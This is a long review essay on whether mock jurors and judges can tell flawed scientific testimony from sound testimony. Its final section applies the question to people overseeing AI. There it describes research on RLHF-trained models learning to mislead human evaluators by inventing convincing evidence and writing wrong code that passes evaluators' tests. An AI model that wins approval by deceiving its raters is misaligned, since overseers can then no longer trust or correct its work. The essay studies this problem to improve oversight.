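Research on eyewitness testimony found similar distrust before anyone had varied the quality of an expert's study. In these trials, an expert tells jurors how different conditions affect the accuracy of an identification. A helpful expert should make jurors more willing to convict when the witness had a good view and less willing when the view was poor.

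One defense expert did roughly this in an experiment that Cutler and Penrod (1995) describe in *Mistaken identification*. Mock jurors watched a videotaped robbery trial in which the conditions for identifying the robber were either poor or good. In the poor conditions, the robber wore a disguise and showed a gun, and the witness viewed a lineup two weeks later with suggestive instructions. In the good conditions, the robber wore no disguise and hid the gun, and the witness viewed the lineup two days later with neutral instructions.

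| | Convictions, poor conditions | Convictions, good conditions | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expert | 38% | 48% | 10 points | 43% |
| Defense expert | 36% | 58% | 22 points | 47% |

The expert widened the gap in convictions between good and poor conditions without lowering the average, so jurors became more sensitive to the conditions but not more skeptical. The defense expert made convictions more common when the identification was probably right, so a defense lawyer would be unwise to call one in every case.

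Cutler and Penrod then added a prosecution expert, who argued that the methods behind eyewitness research are not always reliable. According to Austin, jurors who heard both experts became more skeptical of the identification and less sensitive to the conditions. Penrod and Cutler's own earlier summary, *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking* (1989), is more favorable, reporting that opposing experts produced the largest effects on both sensitivity and skepticism. The finding on skepticism is safer because it is the only one on which the two accounts agree.

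It is surprising that jurors doubted the eyewitness, because a prosecution expert who attacks the research on eyewitness errors should make them more confident in the witness. Perhaps hearing two experts argue about mistaken identifications mainly reminded jurors that witnesses make mistakes.

Austin reports that in a 2004 experiment by Devenport and Cutler, adding a prosecution expert instead made the defense expert less credible to jurors and lowered their opinion of psychology as a science. This fits the idea that jurors treat disagreement between experts as a sign of an unsettled field. But neither set of experiments varied the quality of the defense expert's research, so they can't show whether an opposing expert helps jurors find a flaw.

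A single expert can cause general distrust too. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* cites a review of pre-1995 research in which expert testimony made jurors more skeptical of eyewitnesses in 10 of 12 studies, but more sensitive in only 2 of the 8 studies that could test for sensitivity.

### Would a neutral expert be better?

If jurors distrust experts because each side has hired its own, a judge could appoint one instead. Levett and Kovera suggested studying this option, and Cutler and Penrod had already tested it with a lone expert on eyewitness memory. They reused the footage of the defense expert, but had the judge introduce him as the court's witness and edited the video so that the judge appeared to ask the questions.

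The court's expert lowered convictions from 57 percent to 30 percent but did not make jurors more sensitive to the witnessing conditions. Although he gave the same testimony as the defense expert in the earlier experiment, jurors found him more credible than the earlier jurors had found that expert. Cutler and Penrod suggest that jurors may have trusted him enough to accept his general message, that identifications are often wrong, without working out when it applied.

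The comparison with the defense expert is between two separate experiments, and the experiment with the court's expert had only 144 participants in total, all students. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an expert's neutrality solves the problem. Independent reviewers, such as those Faigman recommends, might help a judge who reads their reasons carefully but also make jurors more skeptical in general. Judges seldom appoint experts. In a survey that Cutler and Penrod cite, only 20 percent of 431 federal judges had ever done so.

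Some courts in Australia and Canada instead use concurrent testimony. The two sides' experts meet without the lawyers before the trial and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. At the trial they testify together about the disagreements and question each other. This could help with the second shortcut, because jurors would learn that the experts agree about most of the research. Kovera's laboratory has collected data on whether concurrent testimony improves jurors' decisions, but its account of the project gives no results.

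### A flow chart

In her dissertation, *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, Levett (2005) tested improvements meant to correct for jurors' attitudes and for how experts present their credentials. She used a murder trial and concluded that the improvements might have potential but needed more research.

In 2015, Jones and Kovera tried a more direct approach and gave the opposing expert a teaching aid. Their undergraduate mock jurors heard a defense expert testify that stress makes eyewitnesses less accurate. The expert relied on a real study in a mock prisoner-of-war camp, where interrogators put some participants under high stress and others under low stress. The next day, the low-stress participants were better at picking their interrogator out of a lineup.

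In the flawed version of the testimony, the people who ran the study's lineups knew which participants had been under high stress. The study in the sound version did not have this flaw. The flaw is experimenter bias, which cross-examination had not clearly helped jurors recognize in the intelligence-test trial.

Each student read about one of the two studies and was in one of four groups:

- no opposing expert;
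- an opposing expert who did not discuss the study's validity;
- an opposing expert who did discuss it; or
- an opposing expert who discussed it and used a flow chart showing how to make an experiment valid.

As in 2008, the opposing expert admitted under cross-examination that the sound study had no threats to its internal validity.

With the flow chart, 71 percent of students correctly judged whether the study was valid, compared with 49 to 58 percent in the other expert conditions. General distrust could not have produced the improvement, because if half the students read about each study, calling every study flawed would be correct only half the time.

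The gain of 13 to 22 percentage points is useful, but many students still couldn't tell whether a study was valid. If they chose between "valid" and "invalid," correcting for guessing lowers 71 percent to about 42, 58 percent to 16 and 49 percent to roughly zero.

Scobie reports that students who heard an opposing expert also rated the sound study higher in quality than the flawed one, even without the chart. The ratings may look better than the judgments of validity because a rating scale can pick up a vague doubt that a yes-or-no question misses. Kovera's own overview gives less credit to the ordinary opposing expert and attributes the improvement to the demonstration.

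The chart may have worked because it taught a rule and then showed students how it applied to this study. It may also have worked simply because students encountered the same points twice. Comparing the chart with a second spoken explanation of the same length would separate these possibilities.

Verdicts again did not reflect the study's quality. Students who saw the chart were less likely to convict, even though the prosecution's expert was the one who used it. Only 32 percent of all students convicted, so the conviction rate could have risen a lot when the defense expert's study was flawed. But Jones and Kovera thought experimenter bias might not have been a serious enough flaw to change anyone's verdict.

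Kovera's overview, written three decades after *Daubert*, cites this experiment as the one exception to the general failure of opposing experts to help jurors, and it mentions no replication. Until someone repeats the experiment with more varied jurors and a different flaw, it is better evidence that the approach is worth developing than that it would work in court.

### What general distrust costs

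If opposing experts make jurors more skeptical of sound and flawed studies alike, whether that does any good overall depends on how many of the studies are flawed. Suppose juries hear 100 contested studies, 50 sound and 50 flawed. They accept 80 percent of each kind without opposing experts, but only 50 percent of each kind with them. Accepting a flawed study or rejecting a sound one counts as a mistake.

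| Jurors' response | Sound studies accepted | Flawed studies accepted | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trust | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| General distrust | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Sensitivity | 40 | 25 | 35 |

General distrust leads jurors to reject 15 flawed studies and 15 sound ones. They still make 50 mistakes, and half of the studies they accept are still flawed. This hurts the parties whose experts did the research properly. If jurors were instead sensitive to flaws, they would reject the same 15 flawed studies without rejecting the 15 sound ones.

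Whether this distrust reduces mistakes depends on the share of studies that are flawed. If 80 of the 100 were flawed, the same distrust would lead jurors to reject 24 more flawed studies and 6 more sound ones, for 18 fewer mistakes overall. If only 20 were flawed, it would lead to 18 more mistakes. When accepting a flawed study is as bad as rejecting a sound one, general distrust is better than general trust only if more than half the studies are flawed.

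In criminal trials, trusting a flawed study and distrusting a sound one are usually not equally bad. Suppose that the study decides the verdict, that sound studies lead to the right verdict and flawed ones to the wrong one, and that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Distrusting the prosecution's studies would then be worthwhile if more than 1 in 11 (about 9 percent) were flawed, and distrusting the defense's only if more than 10 in 11 (about 91 percent) were.

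These figures simplify real trials, where a flawed study can reach a true conclusion and most verdicts depend on other evidence. But they show why the 2008 result is worrying. The defense had called the first expert, so the general distrust led to more convictions, including when the study was sound.

Distrust would also make sense if lawyers called opposing experts mainly against flawed studies, because the presence of a second expert would then suggest a flaw. But lawyers may be no more selective about calling opposing experts than they are about filing motions to exclude. In an experiment Kovera and McAuliff reported in 2009, lawyers were no more inclined to consult their own expert when a study lacked a control group than when it was sound. Some selection could still happen later, if the expert tells the lawyer that the study is sound and the lawyer decides not to call a witness. Nobody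 has measured how often this happens, and the lawyer could also consult another expert.

### When a whole method is doubtful

Scobie argues that researchers have been too quick to treat skepticism as a failure. Jurors evaluating a single psychological study need to know whether that study has a flaw, but with some forensic methods the weakness affects the whole field, as in facial comparison, where an expert compares a suspect's features with those of a person in a photograph or security video. If nobody has shown how often experts using a method are right, jurors have good reason to doubt all of them.

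An experiment by Eastwood and Caldwell (2015) supports using opposing experts in such cases. Mock jurors read about a sexual assault trial in which a prosecution expert overstated what a match between two hairs could prove. In some versions, a defense expert explained that hair comparison is subjective, that hairs from different people can look alike, and that there are no accepted statistics on how often this happens. Jurors who heard the defense expert were less likely to convict.

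Every version with the hair evidence contained the overstatement, so the experiment can't separate sensitivity from skepticism. That matters less here than in the child abuse case, because these limits apply to hair comparison in general. An opposing expert who says "nobody has tested this method" asks jurors to distrust a whole category of evidence, which they seem quite able to do. When the expert instead says "this study has a confound," jurors have to reject one study while still trusting others like it, and so far their verdicts have seldom reflected that distinction.

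## Do deliberation, instructions or teaching aids help?

Real jurors discuss a case before they decide it, and the judge instructs them on how to decide. Most experiments on whether jurors notice flaws in studies left out the discussion and used only standard instructions, so they may underestimate how well juries detect flaws. A juror who sees why a study needs a control group could explain it to the other eleven, and all twelve could learn what to look for from a judge or a short video.

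Discussion seems to help most when someone has already told jurors what is wrong with a study. Judges' instructions have often had no effect or have made jurors doubt good and bad evidence alike. A few teaching aids have helped people tell good evidence from bad. These aids gave guidance on what to check, while a less successful kind only restated the evidence in simpler terms.

### Six jurors and two rat studies

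Salerno and colleagues tested deliberation with 192 students in 32 juries of six. Each jury had three students from the top third on need for cognition and three from the bottom third. The students listened to a trial in which a man blamed his colon cancer on exposure to PCBs at work. The company had clearly exposed him, so the verdict depended on whether PCBs cause cancer. The plaintiff's expert described a rat study that found a link, and the defense's expert described one that found none.

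The strong study had a control group, gave the rats PCBs in a realistic way, and had appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. The weak study had none of these features. The plaintiff had the strong study in half the versions and the defense had it in the rest, so students who simply favored one side would not look like good judges of science.

In every version, lawyers questioned both experts about their credentials, their pay and how often they testified for the same side. Half the juries also heard a lawyer expose the flaws in the weak study. Each student gave a verdict alone, deliberated with the group for up to half an hour, then gave another verdict alone. Salerno and colleagues called a verdict accurate if it matched the strong study. They combined each student's verdict and confidence into a score from 1 (certain of the inaccurate verdict) to 22 (certain of the accurate one).

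The researchers concluded that discussion made students more accurate when the lawyer had exposed the flaws, regardless of their need for cognition. When the lawyer had not, discussion did not help, and students low in need for cognition tended to become less accurate, although that decline narrowly missed statistical significance.

| Average rating | Flaws exposed: before discussion | After | Flaws not exposed: before discussion | After |
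|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of verdict (1 to 22) | 16.28 | 17.51 | 15.27 | 16.52 |
| Credibility of the strong expert (1 to 6) | 4.52 | 5.07 | 4.64 | 4.76 |
| Credibility of the weak expert (1 to 6) | 4.45 | 3.52 | 4.88 | 4.36 |

The averages in the first row don't fit that conclusion well, because accuracy rose by about 1.2 points in both conditions. The conclusion comes from a statistical model that also included each student's need for cognition and which jury they sat on. For juries that had not heard about the flaws, the model estimated that accuracy fell by 3.77 points among students low in need for cognition and rose by 2.12 among those high in it. In juries with equal numbers of each, average accuracy would fall by about 0.8 points, but the actual average rose by 1.25. Salerno and colleagues don't explain the mismatch. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that discussion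 is useless or harmful when nobody has exposed the flaws.

The credibility ratings are better evidence that exposing the flaws made discussion more useful. Students who had heard about the flaws rated the two experts almost equally before discussion, but afterwards they rated the strong expert 1.55 points higher than the weak one. Students who had not heard about the flaws rated the weak expert slightly higher before discussion and the strong expert 0.40 points higher afterwards.

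Salerno and colleagues suggest that this may explain why earlier experiments, in which participants never deliberated, found cross-examination ineffective. Cross-examination might have worked better in the intelligence-test experiment if jurors had been able to discuss the psychologist's admission that her expectations could have affected the result. But the lawyer in the PCB trial criticized only the weak study's methods, so students may have repeated the criticism to one another without judging whether it was fair.

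Exposing a flaw before deliberation can also help by changing which side starts with more jurors. If each of six jurors has an even chance of favoring the better study, at least four will favor it in only 34 percent of juries. If good questioning raises each juror's chance to 75 percent, at least four will favor it in 83 percent of juries. Majorities don't always prevail, but an accurate majority is more likely to prevail than one accurate juror facing five others.

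Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the accurate verdict. About a fifth of the juries ran out of time without agreeing, so 12 or 13 must have agreed on the inaccurate verdict. Juries that reached a verdict therefore followed the better study only about half the time.

The jury verdicts are hard to reconcile with the individual scores. An average of about 17 out of 22 after discussion implies that most students favored the accurate verdict, but nearly as many juries agreed on the inaccurate verdict as on the accurate one. Some students may have accepted a verdict they privately disagreed with, but this would have to be very common to explain the difference. Neither figure reliably indicates how often real juries would follow the better study.

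### Why talk about credentials helped

The students made 3,959 comments during deliberation, and 41 percent were about at least one of the experts. Of the comments about experts, 80 percent concerned substance, such as the missing control group, and 14 percent concerned things like credentials, pay and manner of speaking.

Surprisingly, juries were more likely to reach the accurate verdict when a larger share of their comments about the experts concerned credentials and similar matters. The two experts had similar credentials and pay, so these comments gave jurors no good reason to prefer either one. According to the statistical model, an increase of 10 percentage points in that share would multiply the odds of an accurate verdict by about 1.9, raising a 40 percent chance to 55 percent.

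Salerno and colleagues think the comments helped because a jury has to persuade all its members. A student who noticed the missing control group can convince others who like to follow an argument, but some jurors may not understand the point or care about it. If the student adds that the same expert usually testifies for companies, those jurors get a reason they find easier to accept. Their explanation extends dual-process theory, which usually treats such cues as a distraction for individuals, to groups whose members think in different ways.

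The detailed results fit this explanation. In juries that had heard about the flaws, when students who already favored the accurate verdict commented on credentials, the jury was more likely to reach that verdict. Fellow jurors also rated those students as more persuasive. They found students who favored the inaccurate verdict less persuasive the more those students made such comments. In juries that had not heard about the flaws, it made no clear difference who talked about credentials.

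However, the comments about credentials may not have caused the accurate verdicts, because nobody assigned students to make them. Juries that agreed easily about the science may have had time to discuss the experts' fees. Juries that made more comments overall were less likely to reach the accurate verdict, perhaps because they had more trouble agreeing. Students also rated one another's persuasiveness after the deliberation, when those whose side had won would naturally seem persuasive. The link between comments about credentials and accurate verdicts was only just statistically significant, with 32 juries.

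Even if the explanation is right, it is a poor basis for advice to jurors. In a real trial, an expert with a weak study may have the better credentials, and discussing credentials would then help the wrong side.

### How much do juries discuss the science?

Discussion can correct a mistake about a study only if a juror brings the study up. Jurors in the PCB trial had little else to discuss, but many trials also include witnesses, alibis and physical evidence. The NSF has funded a project on how well jurors "calibrate" to scientific evidence, which means being influenced more by strong evidence than by weak evidence.

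In one part of the project, 303 people from Phoenix formed 50 juries. They watched a 45-minute trial about an armed robbery, then deliberated for up to 45 minutes. Experts testified about mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers. Everyone in the same maternal line normally shares it, so a match can't single out one person as ordinary DNA testing can.

The average juror's remarks about the science made up about 4 percent of all the words spoken in that jury's deliberation. With about six jurors per jury, roughly a quarter of the discussion was about the science, which seems reasonable for a case that also involved other evidence. Individual jurors' shares ranged from nothing to 22 percent.

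Jurors who reasoned better about science talked about it somewhat more. On an 11-question test of scientific reasoning, each additional correct answer was associated with an increase of about 0.3 percentage points in a juror's share. Someone who answered everything correctly would contribute about 3 points more than someone who answered nothing correctly, a sizable difference when the average is 4. But scientific reasoning, numeracy, need for cognition and attitudes toward science together explained only 5.5 percent of the variation. The researchers had so far measured only how much jurors said about the science, not whether it was right.

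There is some evidence that jurors learn from these discussions. In *Science in the Jury Box*, Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2007) showed another mock trial with mitochondrial DNA evidence to 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Delaware, divided into 60 juries of eight. They understood the evidence better after deliberating. About one in six had moderate or substantial work experience related to science or mathematics. With random assignment, roughly 75% of eight-person juries and almost 90% of twelve-person juries would include at least one such person.

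One knowledgeable juror may be enough to correct a mistake about what mitochondrial DNA is, but recognizing a confound takes more specific knowledge, which a nurse or a computer programmer may not have. The juror also has to persuade people who have just heard a confident expert. Most of the accurate students in the PCB trial had half an hour and a clear choice between two studies. In the stepfather's trial, no expert or lawyer mentioned the problem, so the jurors would have had to raise it themselves.

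### Simpler accounts of the evidence

The same NSF-funded project tested teaching aids based on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store information both in exact form and as a "gist", its bottom-line message. A juror might forget what percentage of people a database excluded but remember that the test ruled out nearly everyone. The researchers expected jurors to judge scientific evidence better if the expert gave them the gist directly.

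Researchers tested teaching aids in the robbery trial with 430 jurors in 90 juries. In the stronger version of the evidence, the experts had compared the DNA with a larger database and could exclude more people. For half the juries, the experts used pictures and examples to explain how many people the test could not exclude. Jurors then answered 20 true-or-false questions about the DNA evidence.

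Neither the strength of the evidence nor the aid affected jurors' scores. Jurors who were better at scientific reasoning, better with numbers or higher in need for cognition scored higher. The researchers concluded that jurors were not sensitive to the quality of the evidence, but the test scores can't show this, because someone can understand strong and weak evidence equally well and still trust the weak evidence less. To measure sensitivity, the researchers would need to compare how strong jurors thought the strong and weak evidence were.

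The aid should have improved understanding, so the scores count against it. But it mainly explained one number, and the test also covered other facts about DNA. Jurors may have learned what the aid taught and still gained only a point or so on the whole test.

In the project's brain-scan study, researchers did ask participants about the strength of the evidence. The 469 participants watched a video of a civil trial about a bar patron who fell and hit his head after a bartender allegedly pushed him. The trial had already settled who was responsible, so participants decided only on compensation. A court-appointed neuroscientist testified about the patron's scans. The ratio of useful signal to random noise was 90 to 10 in the stronger version and 50 to 50 in the weaker one. Some participants also saw a graph and heard a plain summary that called the quality "fairly high" or "about average".

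Participants gave the stronger evidence an average rating of 7.44 and the weaker evidence 7.06. The difference was statistically significant but small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. They found the neuroscientist equally credible in both versions, with or without the plain summary.

The unchanged credibility ratings may be sensible, although the project's summary treats them as a failure. The neuroscientist worked for the court and openly reported how noisy the scans were, which gave jurors reason to doubt the data but, if anything, to trust her. The summary may also have understated the problem, because "about average" is a mild description of a scan that contains as much noise as signal.

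The damages awards are harder to explain. A third group, which received the judge's instructions instead of a plain summary, awarded more when the scans were weak. The averages of 11.50 and 10.51 are probably natural logarithms of dollar amounts, equivalent to roughly $99,000 and $37,000. This analysis included only about 280 people across the whole study, and the result was barely significant, so it needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that the instructions caused it.

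The summaries may have added little because jurors already make their own. In notes that 52 jurors took during the robbery trial, slightly more than half of the references to evidence recorded the gist rather than the details. Only 15 percent of references to DNA concerned its reliability, while 40 percent of the jurors wrote something about an expert's qualifications. These jurors seem to have needed more help deciding what to doubt than remembering the main message.

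### What judges tell jurors

A judge could provide this help, and many jurors might trust a judge more than an expert hired by one side. But standard American instructions give little guidance on evaluating science. According to the National Institute of Justice, judges typically tell jurors to treat an expert like any other witness and to accept all, some or none of the testimony. DesPortes (2014) reports in *Jury Instructions on Expert Testimony* that few jurisdictions list factors for jurors to use in judging the value of expert testimony. The jurors in the stepfather's trial read standard instructions, so they would not have learned from them why an interviewer should be blind to the prediction.

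More specific instructions have a mixed record. *Educating Jurors about Forensic Evidence* (Eastwood and Caldwell, 2015) reports an experiment on overstated hair evidence with 155 participants. The judge's instructions had no effect on verdicts, unlike the defense expert's testimony.

Researchers have studied instructions on eyewitness evidence more thoroughly, often testing them with both a strong and a weak identification, which lets them distinguish sensitivity from skepticism. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested one of the most detailed instructions, which New Jersey's courts introduced in 2012. It explains how memory works and what makes a lineup trustworthy, including why the officer running the lineup should not know who the suspect is, a precaution equivalent to blind testing.

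In the experiment, 335 online participants watched a murder trial that depended on one eyewitness. The strong and weak identifications differed in ten ways, and the new instruction covered several of them. For example, under that instruction a lineup should include at least six photographs. The weak lineup had five and the strong one had eight. A control group heard a short instruction based on one from Florida.

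Papailiou and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments. One tested the *Telfaire* instruction, a common warning from the 1970s that reminds jurors to consider whether the witness had a good opportunity to see the offender. The other tested 24 slides about what makes an identification accurate.

| Guidance | Convictions, strong identification | Convictions, weak identification | Difference |
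|---|---|---|---|
| No *Telfaire* instruction | 41% | 3% | 38 points |
| *Telfaire* instruction | 7% | 3% | 4 points |
| Short Florida-style instruction | 26% | 23% | 3 points |
| New Jersey instruction | 12% | 9% | 3 points |
| Standard instructions, no slides | About 30% | About 30% | About 0 |
| Slides | 55% | 16% | 39 points |

The three experiments used different trials and participants, so comparisons are safest within each pair of rows. The *Telfaire* instruction seems to have done harm. Jurors distinguished well between strong and weak identifications without it, but almost always acquitted when they received it. Later research on the same instruction found neither this general distrust of identifications nor any gain in sensitivity.

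The New Jersey instruction cut convictions by more than half for both strong and weak identifications. Papailiou and colleagues call this skepticism without sensitivity. The skepticism is well supported, but the lack of sensitivity is less certain because each group had only about 84 people. After the instruction, the true conviction rate for strong identifications could plausibly be anywhere from 6 percentage points lower than the rate for weak ones to 12 points higher. Convictions were also rare to begin with, so the instruction had little room to lower them selectively. Still, participants said that strong and weak testimony had influenced them about equally, which suggests that they hadn't used the instruction to tell the two apart.

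The more surprising result is that students who saw the slides convicted more often when the identification was strong and less often when it was weak, so the slides did not simply make them suspicious. The participants were 293 undergraduates who read a short description of a trial, and verdicts may be easier to change in that setting than in a courtroom. Papailiou and colleagues also doubt that courts would readily adopt a slide presentation, partly because it is unclear who would give it.

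### A video about forensic testimony

A short video is easier to use in court because a judge can play the same one in every trial. Some courts already show jurors videos about implicit bias. LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues (2023) made a video of about four and a half minutes to teach jurors about fingerprints, shoe prints and tire prints (*Juries that don't understand forensic science can send innocent people to prison*). A narrator explains what forensic experts do, how they compare prints, and which statements the Justice Department's guidelines allow or forbid.

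They give the example of Ledura Watkins, whom a jury convicted of murder in 1976. The only physical evidence was one hair. An expert testified with "reasonable scientific certainty" that it was similar to Watkins's hair, and added that he had done thousands of analyses and had never been wrong. Watkins was innocent and spent more than 41 years in prison. A juror who had watched such a video might have recognized "never been wrong" as a warning sign.

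In a first experiment, LaBat and colleagues asked people to read and rate five improper statements by a forensic expert. Those who had watched the video rated the testimony and the expert lower. The researchers took this as a sign that viewers recognized the violations, but the experiment included no proper statements, which viewers might also have rated lower.

The second experiment fixed this problem. *Improving Juror Comprehension of Forensic Testimony and Its Effects on Decision-Making* (Goldfarb, Lothridge and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants watched a 45-minute mock trial in which the forensic testimony either followed the guidelines or, in the low-quality version, broke three of them. Participants watched the video before the trial, received special instructions after it, got both, or got neither. Another group watched the trial without forensic evidence. The researchers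 recruited 641 adults online, of whom 509 finished and passed the attention checks. The journal article gives 641 as the number of participants, but either figure leaves more than 100 people in each group in the comparisons below.

People who had watched the video rated low-quality testimony 0.60 standard deviations less valid than high-quality testimony. If we randomly picked one person who heard each version, the one who heard the high-quality testimony would give the higher rating about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time if quality made no difference. Low-quality testimony also lowered ratings of the expert's credibility by 0.52 standard deviations and trustworthiness by 0.67. Without the video, quality made almost no difference to any of these ratings.

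This is better evidence of sensitivity than most experiments on safeguards provide. The main limitation is that the researchers defined low-quality testimony by the Justice Department's guidelines, which the video had just explained. Participants mainly had to recognize the kinds of statement the guidelines forbid. An expert who worded his conclusions properly but used an unproven method would have broken none of these rules. The video might even make such an expert more convincing, because jurors who know the rules would notice that he follows them.

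Verdicts and ratings of the print evidence itself did not change. This may be partly reasonable, since a match can still be fairly strong when an expert exaggerates it by calling the comparison "error free". But jurors who no longer trust the expert should usually be less sure of the match too, because they have only his word that the prints correspond. The video seems to have left jurors to make that inference themselves, as cross-examination often did.

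The special instructions had no effect, either alone or with the video.

### Why some aids worked

The forensic video, the eyewitness slides and an opposing expert's flow chart on how to make an experiment valid all explained what makes evidence good or bad. The aids in the DNA and brain-scan studies told jurors what a result meant but not how to judge it. For example, a juror who learns that a scan's quality is "about average" still has to know whether average is good enough.

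Specific criteria can't be the whole explanation, because the New Jersey instruction had them too. It covered how many photographs a lineup needs and why the officer should not know who the suspect is, but jurors still doubted strong and weak identifications about equally. This may be because the instruction emphasizes that eyewitnesses make mistakes and that jurors must examine such evidence carefully, and jurors may remember that warning better than the list of factors. The forensic video and the flow chart also showed what sound evidence looks like, which gives people a reason to trust it.

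Timing may also matter. People watched the forensic video before the trial, so they could look for improper statements as the expert spoke. The New Jersey instruction and the special instructions in the video experiment came after the testimony, when jurors had to recall details that had not seemed important at the time. But the video differed from the special instructions in both format and timing, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Researchers could separate the two effects by having a judge read the video's script to one group before the trial and showing the video to another group afterwards.

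A lesson for the kind of study in the stepfather's trial would have to cover control groups, confounds and blind testing, with a sound example beside each flawed one. If the judge showed it before the testimony, it would come from someone neutral and could prepare jurors to notice the flaw themselves and raise it in deliberation, even if no lawyer did. The experiments so far have tested parts of this plan separately. The forensic video taught people about wording, the flow chart came from one side's witness, and the juries in the PCB trial depended on a lawyer to expose the flaws.

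## Can people spot invalid reasoning in the work of capable AI?

People who judge the work of AI systems face much the same task as the mock jurors. In direct tests, they catch many contradictions and invented details in a model's reasoning but often miss skipped steps. In one experiment, they also missed more errors after training had made the models better at winning approval. Written critiques by a second model help people find more errors, while debates between two models have helped in only some experiments.

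### When a missed flaw earns a reward

Companies train chatbots such as ChatGPT partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. The model writes several answers to a question.
2. People rate the answers or choose the one they prefer.
3. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict those ratings.
4. Training adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

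A rater who misses a flaw therefore makes similar flaws more likely in future answers. If raters approve 80 percent of both sound and flawed answers, training does nothing to discourage the flaw. If flawed answers read a little more smoothly and raters approve 85 percent of them, training favors them.

General skepticism doesn't solve this problem, because training depends on which answers score higher than others, and a rater who takes a point off every answer doesn't change the answers' ranking. Only sensitivity to flaws in the reasoning helps. General distrust can still reduce mistakes in court when most of the studies are flawed, and it may be useful after training, when someone decides whether to act on an answer.

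The jury experiments suggest that untrained raters will miss some flaws even when they know the relevant facts, but don't show how many. Mock jurors heard the evidence once, couldn't test anything and never learned whether they had been right. Raters, by contrast, may judge hundreds of answers, get feedback, look things up and run a program to see if it works. Some raters are also specialists.

Other differences make the raters' job harder. In the mock trials, psychologists planted a few flaws in the testimony and stated the facts needed to spot them, but an AI-written report may omit such facts. Training also discourages the flaws that raters catch but not the ones they miss, so a growing share of the remaining errors will be hard to see. Raters' error rates could therefore be higher or lower than those from mock trials.

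### Flaws planted in a model's explanation

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that closely resembles the ones with jurors. The researchers gave each of 800 online workers a picture and a short description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable, and the model's step-by-step explanation. They started with sound explanations and edited some to leave out an important step, contradict an earlier statement or include an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

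| Explanation | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About 15 percent of people reported an error in the sound explanations, so sensitivity to a flaw is the increase in reports above that rate. A missing step raised reports by only 24 percentage points, compared with 54 for contradictions and 51 for invented details. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but has to work out for herself that a step is missing, much as jurors had to work out why a confound mattered.

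Everyone answered a direct question about errors, which probably made them more alert than people who read a chatbot's answer for their own purposes. But they were judging moral questions, where it is hard for people to tell bad reasoning from a conclusion they dislike, so some may have reported an error because they disagreed with the model.

In Park and colleagues' study, a missing step lowered trust by 0.37 points, a small but statistically significant drop, and people who reported errors tended to trust the system less. The drop was small mainly because most people didn't report the missing step. These results are a little more encouraging than the paper's conclusion that people trust flawed reasoning when they agree with its outcome.

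Confident wording, such as "definitely" or "without doubt", cut the odds that someone would report an error by almost 40 percent. If 40 percent of people would report an error in neutrally worded reasoning, about 29 percent would report one in the confident version. This estimate combines sound and flawed explanations, so the wording may have made people less suspicious in general rather than worse at telling the two apart. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also reports that people who evaluated AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which serve as shortcuts for judging quality, much as an expert's credentials do.

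Missing steps were also the most common flaw the researchers found in unedited explanations from six models. Models that tried to find the planted errors had the same weakness as people, catching most contradictions and inventions but far fewer omissions.

### Training a model to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human approval makes its errors harder to catch. They trained small models this way on two tasks and compared people's judgments of the models' answers before and after the training.

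In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after the training.

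Each reading model was trained using one of two reward models. The first predicted how people would judge answers to the same kind of question, and the second predicted which chatbot responses the public prefers. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' overall error rate, before → after | Wrong answers they approved, before → after |
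|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three cases, while the models' answers became hardly any more accurate.

In the programming figures, approvals rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4. Approving another wrong program adds an error, while approving another correct one removes an error. So if the share of correct programs stayed the same, almost all the extra approvals went to wrong programs, which means the evaluators had become worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones as well as more willing to approve programs.

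The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet nine of the ten made more mistakes. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote and were harder to read. In the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently.

The researchers rewarded the model for passing easy tests because evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs in the same way. This reward also predicted an evaluator's judgment almost as well as another evaluator's judgment did. Both facts weigh against the objection that the reward built the programming result into the design. Models rewarded for being correct misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than this kind of training in general.

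The time limits are a more serious reason not to generalize. The passages averaged roughly 3,700 English words (about 5,000 tokens), which take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, and evaluators had three. They often had to rely on the model's description of the passage, and the experiment doesn't show how they would have done with an hour. The models were also small even for 2024. Today's models make fewer errors on such tasks, but that alone doesn't make the remaining errors easier to spot.

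### Errors in the work of newer models

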